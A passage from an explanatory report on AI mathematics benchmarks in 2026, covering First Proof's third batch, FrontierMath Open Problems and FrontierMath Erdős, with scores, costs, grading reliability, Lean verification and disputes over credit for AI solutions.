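ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved Problem 6, which had taken its authors months, for $11, and the referees called the proof essentially flawless. But no system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which Guth had solved in a fraction of that time as a postdoctoral researcher. The months spent on Problem 6 probably included false starts and work on related questions, so they are not a reliable measure of its difficulty.

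### The third batch: nine out of ten

For the third batch, the organisers raised the limit on the human proofs to 12 pages. They tested five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026, and thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University later that week. The scores below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), and the costs from a First Proof press release (2026).

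| System | Main model | Correct, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. For ProofCouncil, that is true only if one credits it with Problem 6, because its official total in June was six.

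Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run. Referees found major errors in every one of its proofs and judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Kimi K3 also solved 97.5% of the corrected SWE-bench Pro tasks, so a high coding score is weak evidence of a model's ability to write research proofs. But the First Proof result comes from a single harness, and MerLean's result suggests that a harness can lower a model's score. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved fewer problems than Astra did alone. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

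The organisers also introduced a penalty for wrong answers. Referees scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct, and a system that submitted nothing scored 0. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with probability *q* of being right can expect

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

from submitting, which is positive only if *q* is above one half. It should therefore stay silent when it thinks its proof is more likely wrong than right.

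Siege solved three of the ten problems, submitted inadequate proofs for two, and declined to answer the other five. MerLean solved four and submitted inadequate proofs for the other six. A ranking by correct answers alone puts MerLean ahead, but a mathematician who had to check the proofs might well prefer Siege because it submitted fewer inadequate ones.

Referees now also scored exposition and attribution separately. They considered the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research* that only four of ProofCouncil's answers received full marks for exposition, although nine were correct.

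### How often do referees disagree?

The editors' written summaries for the second batch describe disagreements over the grades of only two of the 39 proofs, and neither could have changed the number of problems solved. On one answer to Problem 1, the referees were divided between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions", both passing grades. On one answer to Problem 8, they debated between "major revisions" and rejection, both failing grades.

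The referees met in person and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, so they were not completely independent. Each also had only two days to read up to four proofs of as many as 12 pages, and Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs took hours to decipher. Agreement under these conditions is good evidence that a proof's overall argument works, but weaker evidence that every line is right.

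Referees can also overlook the same gap, especially if they know how to fill it themselves. They usually rely on published theorems without proving them again, so an invented or misquoted citation is dangerous. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recommends that reviewers state which arguments they reconstructed and which results they accepted from the literature. First Proof publishes the referees' reports, so other mathematicians can at least see what was checked.

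### Models as graders

First Proof could use many more problems if models could grade proofs reliably, but in 2025 they could not. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad but graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy, according to research cited in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026).

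Google's entry in the first batch allows a small comparison between a model's verdicts and experts' verdicts. Before anyone read Aletheia's proofs, Gemini 3 Deep Think reviewed them, revised two and rejected one. Experts then judged the remaining 12 and considered three inadequate. One had a critical flaw, one lacked necessary detail, and one used an outdated definition and so answered a different question. Experts therefore faulted a quarter of the proofs that the model had passed. The disputed proof for Problem 8 is not one of the three.

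Giving a model less to read at a time can improve its grading. Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite each proof as short blocks with stated assumptions and conclusions, then check each block separately. They repeated the process several times and rejected a proof if any run found an error. On competition problems, this method and an ordinary reading of the whole proof both found around 90% of the faulty steps, but the block method raised fewer false alarms. On research papers with known mistakes, it also found more of the errors than the ordinary reading did. Adding runs catches more errors but also flags more sound steps, so the right number of runs depends on which mistake is worse.

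The team, with Abouzaid as a co-author, also turned the referees' reports from First Proof's second batch into a test for graders, with 16 proofs and 24 marked errors. The referees' judgments are the answer key, so a model would be penalized for finding an error they missed.

Later systems still accept faulty work. Ansatz, a system described by Jiang and colleagues, builds long proofs out of smaller claims. In one experiment, it reviewed its own claims and accepted 828 of them. A fresh model then rechecked 206 of those and rejected 20, or 10%. It rejected 4 of the 12 it rechecked for Guth's Problem 4, on which no system had made much progress in June. The researchers did not choose the rechecked claims at random, and the fresh model could also have been wrong.

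Ansatz's scores are not comparable with the referees' scores. Its researchers report that it solved nine problems in the third batch, the same number as ProofCouncil, but a model graded those solutions by comparing their conclusions with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. Ansatz also solved one of the nine only after the researchers had lifted the time limit.

Repeating a model's review may add little if every run misses the same errors, but a differently designed checker can find some of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof drafted by GPT-6 Pro, in which an automatic referee called OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. In each of eleven papers released by OpenAI, it also found a mistake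 that the company's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed those mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions survived.

Software faults can distort the verdicts too. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a trial in which a panel of three models reviewed a false proof. Two rejected it for mathematical reasons. The third returned a connection error, which the program recorded as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous.

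Models can already help referees by flagging steps that need a closer look. To show that models can replace referees, researchers would need to compare the two on the same proofs, including correct ones. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) comes with data for such a comparison, listing human verdicts on each submission beside those of three small models.

### How precise is a score out of ten?

Even with perfect grading, ten problems give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 7 out of 10, and about 56% to almost 100% for ProofCouncil, which scored 9. If their results differed on only two problems, ProofCouncil succeeded on both. With two equally good systems, the same system would succeed on both differing problems half the time.

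Humanize, the open-weight system, failed all ten problems. A system that could solve a quarter of such problems would fail all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ = 0.056), so Humanize's true success rate could be well above zero, but it is very unlikely to be close to Astra's.

Comparisons between batches are even weaker. OpenAI's model went from five correct answers in June to seven in October, a gain of 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 21. The problems were also different and the page limit was higher, so the measured gain could be larger or smaller than the real improvement. The fall in cost from $117 to $36 is easier to interpret because it does not depend on the referees or on a few borderline proofs.

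Reducing the standard error to five percentage points for a system that solves 70% of problems would take 0.7 × 0.3/0.05² = 84 problems. With three referees for each problem, First Proof would need about 250 specialists instead of thirty, and eight times as many unpublished results.

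## FrontierMath Open Problems: unsolved questions ranked by importance

First Proof needs thirty specialists for each batch of ten problems, because people have to read the proofs. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids most of this reading by requiring solutions in a form that a program can check. Nobody had solved any of the problems when Epoch AI chose them. Epoch AI released a pilot with 14 problems in January 2026 and expanded it to 50 in July. It ranks the problems by how much a solution would matter to mathematicians.

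### Hard to find, easy to check

Some mathematical objects are very hard to find but easy to recognise. In one of the pilot problems, described in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois*, the solver must find a degree-23 polynomial that has whole-number coefficients and the Mathieu group M₂₃ as its Galois group.

A polynomial of degree 23 normally has 23 roots, the numbers at which it equals zero. Its Galois group consists of the rearrangements of those roots that preserve every algebraic equation, with rational coefficients, connecting them. For nearly all polynomials of this degree, the group contains all 23! rearrangements (about 2.6 × 10²²). For the group to be M₂₃, which contains only 10,200,960, the roots must be connected in very unusual ways. M₂₃ is one of 26 exceptional groups called sporadic. Between 1984 and 1989, researchers showed that the other 25 are Galois groups of polynomials with rational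 coefficients, according to *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026).

A model submits its polynomial as one line of text in the notation of Magma, an algebra program, and every coefficient must have fewer than 100 digits. Software can then calculate the polynomial's Galois group.

Most wrong answers would fail a much quicker test, which is to pick a prime number, replace each coefficient with its remainder on division by that prime, and factor the resulting polynomial modulo that prime. If the degree stays at 23 and no factor repeats, the degrees of the factors are the cycle lengths of some rearrangement in the Galois group. M₂₃ allows only 12 combinations of cycle lengths, and none includes a cycle of 22, so a factor of degree 22 rules the polynomial out.

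Finding the right polynomial is much harder. Epoch AI thought that even a large, highly optimised search could not find it, so a solver would need a theoretical idea about where to look.

Epoch AI tests its verifiers on easier, already solved versions of the problems, called warm-ups. The warm-up for this problem used M₂₂, a smaller group for which mathematicians already had polynomials. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-ups but made little progress on the open versions, and sometimes gave up after recognising that a problem was open.

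Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check infinitely many cases. The solver therefore submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a simple search. Passing is strong evidence that the method works in general, but it is not a proof. Epoch AI also accepts numerical evidence. For example, a program that factored certain very large integers within a set time would almost certainly contain a new mathematical idea, even if nobody could yet prove why it worked.

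Writing a separate verifier for each problem takes a lot of work. Epoch AI could instead have asked for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It decided against this partly because some of the problems are hard to state in Lean, and because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs.

### Four levels of importance

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the criteria for the four tiers.

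| Tier | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | The problem is at least 10 years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It is connected to wider questions, but no large research program treats it as a priority. |
| Solid Result | Even a strong specialist would be pleased to produce work of this standard regularly, but few people outside the subfield would pay attention. |
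| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would notice the solution and try to understand its outline. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be one of the year's best results. |

In the pilot, the mathematicians who proposed the problems rated them. For the July version, an editorial board reviewed each proposal and turned down any that fell below the lowest tier. Its members are Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. Litt and Romik had written problems for the original FrontierMath. If a problem could fit more than one tier, it went into the lower one, because Epoch AI did not want to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it.

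The original FrontierMath tiers rank problems by difficulty, from hours to weeks of expected human work. Difficulty is much harder to judge when nobody has solved the problem. Contributors to the pilot guessed how long the best-qualified mathematician would need to have an even chance of success, and their answers ranged from a few weeks to ten years. Many warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

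Before a problem is solved, mathematicians can judge its importance more reliably than its difficulty. An importance rating also doesn't depend on who solves the problem. Models solved some of the original FrontierMath problems because they knew an obscure theorem, which made the difficulty ratings misleading. An answer to an open question is no less useful if a model finds it through a shortcut.

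However, an important problem may turn out to be easy. Bloom points out that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and later found a short, simple proof. Solving a Major Advance problem is therefore more valuable than solving a Moderately Interesting one, but it doesn't necessarily show that a model has greater ability. The editors' tastes also differ, and Litt admits that he doesn't care for some of the problems and accepted them on the word of specialists.

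### Limits of the list

Because answers must be checkable, the benchmark favours problems that can be solved by constructing an object or an algorithm. Combinatorics and number theory are overrepresented, and problems that require a new general theory are hard to include. Romik gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The benchmark could check a disproof of it but not a proof.

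Some of the problems have no solution in the required form, because the object either doesn't exist or is too large for the verifier to handle. Epoch AI combined very rough guesses for each problem and concluded that the share of such problems is very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40%. For 50 problems, that means 5 to 20. Epoch AI left out problems that most mathematicians expect to have no solution, but kept some important ones on which mathematicians have no clear view, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

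A program can check an object but not a claim that no such object exists. So if someone publishes an accepted proof that a problem has no solution, Epoch AI will handle the problem manually. It will mark the problem as solved by AI if the proof came mainly from AI, and otherwise remove it.

On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems, one about surfaces with many singular points and one about knots, because their verifier programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. The knot problem, which had been the pilot's example of a Breakthrough, called for an algorithm that decides whether a given knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once. Within about six weeks, Epoch AI had removed a third problem because it was no longer confident that any counterexample would be small enough to check.

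### Why models get no percentage

Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, because the solution becomes public and later models could look it up. A model released in December therefore faces a different list from one released in July, so percentage scores for the two would not be comparable.

An overall percentage would also be hard to interpret because some problems may have no solution, so nobody knows the highest attainable score. If 40% of the problems have none, a perfect solver could reach only 60%. Litt expects that nobody will ever know when models have saturated the benchmark.

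Epoch AI wants the list to put news about AI in mathematics in context. Companies announce the open problems their models solve, but a fixed list also shows which ones remain unsolved. Epoch AI runs new models from the main developers on each problem four times, with a limit of one million tokens per attempt. In June it stopped showing failed attempts on its website, which makes it harder for readers to see how many attempts each model has made.

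Which company solves a problem first depends partly on who spends the most computing time on it. Epoch AI owns the new benchmark outright, and anyone can buy access to the verifiers, but by late November only OpenAI had done so. A verifier lets a developer check large numbers of attempts automatically, but it contains no answers, so having it is less of an advantage than having the original FrontierMath solutions.

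### The first solution

GPT-5.4 Pro solved the first problem in March 2026. The problem came from a 2019 paper by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to solve it then and in several later attempts.

A hypergraph is a set of points together with groups of those points, which can overlap and be of any size. The goal is to build a hypergraph with as many points as possible, where every point is in at least one group and, for any selection of groups, at most *n* points belong to exactly one of the selected groups, where *n* is a fixed number.

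For *n* = 2, three points are possible. Let the groups be {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Either group alone gives a count of 2, and so do both together, because point 2 then belongs to two groups and drops out. For larger *n*, Brian and Larson's construction reaches *k*ₙ points, where *k*₁ = 1 and

*k*ₙ = ⌊*n*/2⌋ + *k*₍⌊*n*/2⌋₎ + *k*₍⌊(*n*+1)/2⌋₎.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The formula gives 3 points for *n* = 2, 8 for *n* = 4 and 43 for *n* = 15.

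The solver had to beat this bound by a constant factor, starting no later than *n* = 15, where the construction needed at least 44 points. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, a model had to submit a Python function that takes *n* and returns the list of groups. The function had to finish within ten minutes on an ordinary laptop for values of *n* up to 100.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price were the first to get a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Geby Jaff got one shortly afterwards. Brian confirmed the first solution and said it removed an inefficiency in his and Larson's construction. He had wondered whether the same approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. He planned to write up the solution for publication. The project *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* later formalized the result in Lean.

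Brian rated the problem Moderately Interesting before anyone solved it. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, he expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal and fairly likely to raise new questions. His reaction afterwards was consistent with those expectations.

One reader of the announcement compared the result to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. On this view, Barreto and Price deserved the credit for finding the right prompts. Other models solved the problem when Epoch AI ran them in its standard harness, which is good evidence against this view.

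| Model | Successes in four attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

Four attempts are too few to show that any one model could not do it, since a model that succeeds on a quarter of attempts would fail all four about 32% of the time. But three such models would fail all twelve attempts only about 3% of the time, so the newer models probably were better. Epoch AI did not check whether the newer models could also prove that their constructions work for every *n*.

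In July, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because it did not meet the minimum standard of importance, and said the AI solution had nothing to do with the decision. The published criteria support the removal, since the problem was only seven years old and the recorded attempts were by the two people who had posed it. In March, Epoch AI had removed another problem with an AI solution, on the grounds that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. Both decisions may be correct, but the AI solutions had probably drawn attention to these problems. If Epoch AI examines solved problems more closely than unsolved ones, the record will understate what models have done.

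### Later solutions and who gets the credit

The next problems to be solved were more important, but it was harder to say who deserved the credit. The table lists the main cases up to early December 2026.

| Problem | Tier | Solved by | Epoch AI's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey hypergraphs | Moderately Interesting | GPT-5.4 Pro, March | AI, problem later removed |
| Galois group of the 2-adic numbers | Solid Result | Claude Fable 5, June | AI |
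| Polynomial for M₂₃ | Major Advance, in the pilot | Six mathematicians using AI, August | Humans, before a change of policy |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Not given in the ruling | Three people and Claude, August | AI, provisionally |

The second problem is about the 2-adic numbers, a number system based on divisibility by 2. The solver has to find a short list of generators and equations that determines a very large group, the symmetries of all polynomial equations over these numbers. Mathematicians already had such a description for every prime except 2. On 9 June, David Roe, who proposed the problem, got an answer from Claude Fable 5 that the verifier accepted. Two weeks later, David Turturean got an accepted answer from GPT-5.5 Pro.

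Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* explains that the verifier's approval does not prove the answer correct in this case. Roe and Turturean began working with GPT-5.5 Pro to see whether it could prove its own answer, and later wrote up the solution. Epoch AI still credits Fable 5, the first model to find an acceptable answer.

Huang and colleagues found the polynomial for M₂₃ by building a family of polynomials that depend on a parameter, then obtaining an explicit example from it. One of the six authors said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's, and another said people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI therefore ruled on 11 August that humans had solved the problem.

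A day later it credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can verify one of order 668 by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. The standard methods for constructing one of that order need either 667 or 333 to be a power of a prime, and neither is. *new hadamard matrices*, a blog post on the result, guesses that Anthropic combined new ideas and a strong model with a lot of computation, improving an approximate solution until it became exact. If so, one of the caveats Epoch AI published in January may apply, since a solution that relies on a very large search shows less mathematical insight than the problem's rank suggests.

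On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", and applied it to several problems. The label is for problems that people solved by actively directing a model and would probably not have solved without one. Epoch AI recommends counting these as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. The previous policy counted them as human solutions, so the number of AI solutions can rise without any more problems being solved.

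The smooth Poincaré conjecture could become the first top-tier problem to be solved. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that OpenAI had released six papers, dated 4 December, in which an internal model disproved it. The conjecture says that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, and the papers construct spaces for which this is false. Epoch AI's rulings up to 27 November predate the papers and so don't credit the disproof, but its past decisions suggest that it will. It credited the Hadamard matrix after a researcher at Anthropic reported the result, and OpenAI's papers likewise provide a construction, though it is unclear whether the verifier can read it.

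### How the editors' forecasts fared

Epoch AI published the three editors' expectations in July 2026. Romik, whose predictions were the most specific, expected AI to prove at least one dramatic new result within a year, and it did so in about two months. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can fail. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, and each carries a $1 million prize.

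Romik also expected the kinds of breakthrough AI could produce to remain quite limited for at least a year. The proofs would be fairly short, and most would find counterexamples or rare objects. The Navier–Stokes result and the exceptions to the Poincaré conjecture both fit the prediction about counterexamples and rare objects. In the Navier–Stokes case, a single flow that breaks down is enough to show that the equations can fail.

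The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not fit either part. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) dates it to 20 November and attributes it to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models. The hypothesis is a general statement, so no single example could prove it. The proof is also long, even allowing for the steps that Lean proofs include and papers leave out. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a condensed version of 76,000 lines.

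Other results are also evidence against Romik's forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists the results that OpenAI released on 1 August, which include a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes, but also general limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 (21%) of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October are counterexamples. Few of the 372 are breakthroughs, so they are weaker evidence against the forecast than the Riemann hypothesis.

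Results on the benchmark itself could hardly have disproved this forecast. Nearly all the problems call for a construction or a counterexample, so almost any solution would have seemed to confirm the forecast.

Bloom expected people and models to solve some of the problems together, and within weeks Epoch AI had added its new label because of such collaborations. He also predicted that solutions would come in batches separated by long quiet periods. Litt similarly expected a run of mostly easy problems to be solved over the following months and years, and then a lull. The two August rulings came a day apart, which is consistent with a batch, but four months is too short to test whether a lull will follow.

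Bloom's larger question was whether AI can invent new techniques. In July, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive results so far had used known techniques. Scientific American made a similar point about an AI proof that a few loops can cover every suitable network twice. The proof mainly combined methods that people had already tried. A verifier doesn't help answer Bloom's question, because it accepts any correct object however the solver found it, so mathematicians still have to study the solutions.

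## FrontierMath Erdős: open conjectures checked by computer

AI companies announced many solutions to open problems in 2026, but Terence Tao argued in a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians that these announcements are poor evidence of how capable the models are. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists the four weaknesses he identified and presents a benchmark that Epoch AI built to avoid them. The benchmark contains 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so that a computer can check every step.

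### What the announcements leave out

Tao points out that companies announce successes but not failures, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. He also notes that companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what the computing cost, that mathematicians may have steered the model with unpublished prompts, and that part of a solution may already have been in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely try the same problems under the same conditions.

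In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to the briefing *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had instead found ten existing papers. Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Failures get much less attention than claimed successes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database in which only 1 to 2% of AI attempts at Erdős problems succeeded.

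The new benchmark deals with most of these complaints. Epoch AI fixed the list of conjectures in advance and reports the result for every one. Each model gets the same budget and the same published harness, and no human helps it.

Overlap with earlier work is harder to rule out. An open conjecture has no complete solution for a model to copy, but a model can still assemble a proof from known methods, and experts may need a long time to judge how much of the proof is new.

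### How Bloom chose the conjectures

Bloom's website lists 1,217 Erdős problems, 652 of which were unsolved in August 2026. Scientific American called them a useful benchmark because there are so many. Bloom had argued against using them this way because they vary so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until his website revived them, and solving them took only slight variations on well-known techniques. A model could therefore solve dozens without doing anything a specialist would find impressive.

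Some AI solutions were much more significant. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Bloom estimated that by August AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

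For the benchmark, he picked the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He set no upper limit on difficulty.

He also tried to ensure that solving one problem would not immediately solve another. The exception is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each, and proving one would settle all three.

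Bloom calls the selection personal. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A single new idea about Sidon sets might solve several of these problems, although that would surprise him.

### One conjecture from English to Lean

The oldest problem on the list is probably number 1 on Bloom's website, which Erdős posed in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller.

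Suppose a set of this kind has *n* members, all between 1 and *N*. Erdős conjectured that the ratio *N*/2ⁿ always stays above some fixed positive number. The ratio is 8/16, or 0.5, for the powers of two above, and 7/16, or about 0.44, for the other set. The best construction known before 2026 brought it down to about 0.22.

In Lean, the conjecture can be written like this:

```
∃ c : ℝ, 0 < c ∧ ∀ (N : ℕ) (A : Finset ℕ),
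  N ≠ 0 → A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N →
  (∀ S ⊆ A, ∀ T ⊆ A, S.sum id = T.sum id → S = T) →
  c * 2 ^ A.card ≤ N
```

The first line means that some positive number *c* makes the rest true for every whole number *N* and every finite set *A*. The next two lines require that *N* is not zero, that the members of *A* lie between 1 and *N*, and that different subsets of *A* have different sums. The last line is the conclusion that *c* times 2ⁿ is at most *N*, where *n* is the size of *A*.

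The translation fails without the condition that *N* is not zero. If *N* is 0, *A* must be the empty set, which meets the other conditions. The last line then requires *c* to be at most 0, which contradicts the first line. A model could disprove the version without this condition in a few lines, but that would not help answer Erdős's question.

A model can submit a proof of the Lean statement or of its negation. GPT-6 Astra proved the negation by showing that *N*/2ⁿ can be as small as one likes, and the proof passed the automatic check. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the proof constructs larger and larger grids of fractions whose determinants approach zero, and uses them to build the sets. It does not give the number of members a set needs to reach a given ratio, though Bloom thinks a little more work could probably supply this.

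### What the checker guarantees

Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, checks each submission. It accepts a submission only if the proof establishes exactly the statement on file, leaves every definition behind that statement unchanged, and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets authors mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", but Comparator counts the gap as an extra assumption and rejects the proof.

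Comparator also reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks each logical step. Only the text of the proof leaves the model's working environment, so tampering with the copy of Lean there does not help a model pass the check.

People must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely has bugs, but that they should only very rarely let a false proof through. Lean's guarantee is stronger than that of First Proof's referees, who may overlook a gap, and that of the purpose-built verifiers in FrontierMath: Open Problems that accept numerical evidence.

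The bigger risk is that the Lean statement does not express the intended conjecture, as in the version of problem 1 that allows *N* to be zero. Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI had models write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Epoch AI's staff say they are not Lean experts and were seeking further reviews in September. In the collection of *Annals of Mathematics* theorems discussed earlier, 11 of 50 translations were wrong even after human review. At that rate, about four of these 18 statements would be faulty, but Erdős's conjectures are usually much simpler to state.

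Even a short statement can be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and their variants. The agent resolved nine, including part of problem 741, in which the word "density" could have any of several definitions. It disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

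In the benchmark's first results, four of the five models solved nothing, so the list probably contains no mistake as easy to exploit as a missing "*N* is not zero" condition. These results would not reveal a fault that makes a conjecture harder.

Writing everything in Lean also makes the task harder than ordinary mathematics. The proof for the unit distance problem took 18 pages in English, and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the paper could cite but Lean's library did not yet contain. A model that found such a proof might run out of money before formalising it, so the scores may considerably understate mathematical ability.

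### The September 2026 results

Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It could run programs and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but had no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

Astra had in fact solved three problems. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the harness calculated Astra's costs using the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Epoch AI recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that had cost $300 or less. The disproof of problem 1 had cost $405, so Epoch AI left it out.

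This was fair to the other models, but it can't show exactly what Astra would have done with $300. When Astra had spent $300, its budget display showed about $160. It might have worked differently if the display had shown that the money was running out.

Astra succeeded in only two of 68 attempts, so the 95% interval for its success rate runs from under 1% to about 10%. Its lead of two problems over each of the other models is also weak evidence by itself. However, Epoch AI retried the same problems with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the agent, and these attempts show that its two successes were not luck.

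| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sets with distinct subset sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74, colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126, primes that divide sums | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548, trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571, growth rates in graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

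Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while the other four models made eight attempts at them in all and failed each time. If each of those attempts had a 50% chance of success, the chance of all eight failing would be 1 in 256. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126.

The extra attempts raised Astra's total from 2 conjectures to 5, but its official score remains 3%. At $300 per attempt, the benchmark run would have cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each counted solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems. Most of the money was spent on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 of the problems that Astra never solved. Astra made only about three attempts at each of these, so it might have solved some of them with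 more.

### A short proof of an old conjecture

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, has the easiest of the five solutions to explain. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture says that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, if *k* ≤ *n*. The case *k* = 3 holds because the only tree is a path through three points, and a graph with more than *n*/2 edges must have a point on at least two of them.

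Astra's proof adds up, over every possible ordering of the *n* points, the number of points joined to the first one. Each point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orderings, and adding up the number of edges at every point counts each edge twice. If the graph has *m* edges, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!.

The main step is to show, by building up the tree, that this total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! plus a second count. The second count covers the cases in which a copy of the tree starts at the front point and lies within the part of the line being considered. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, the second count is zero, so

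2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!.

Dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain the tree.

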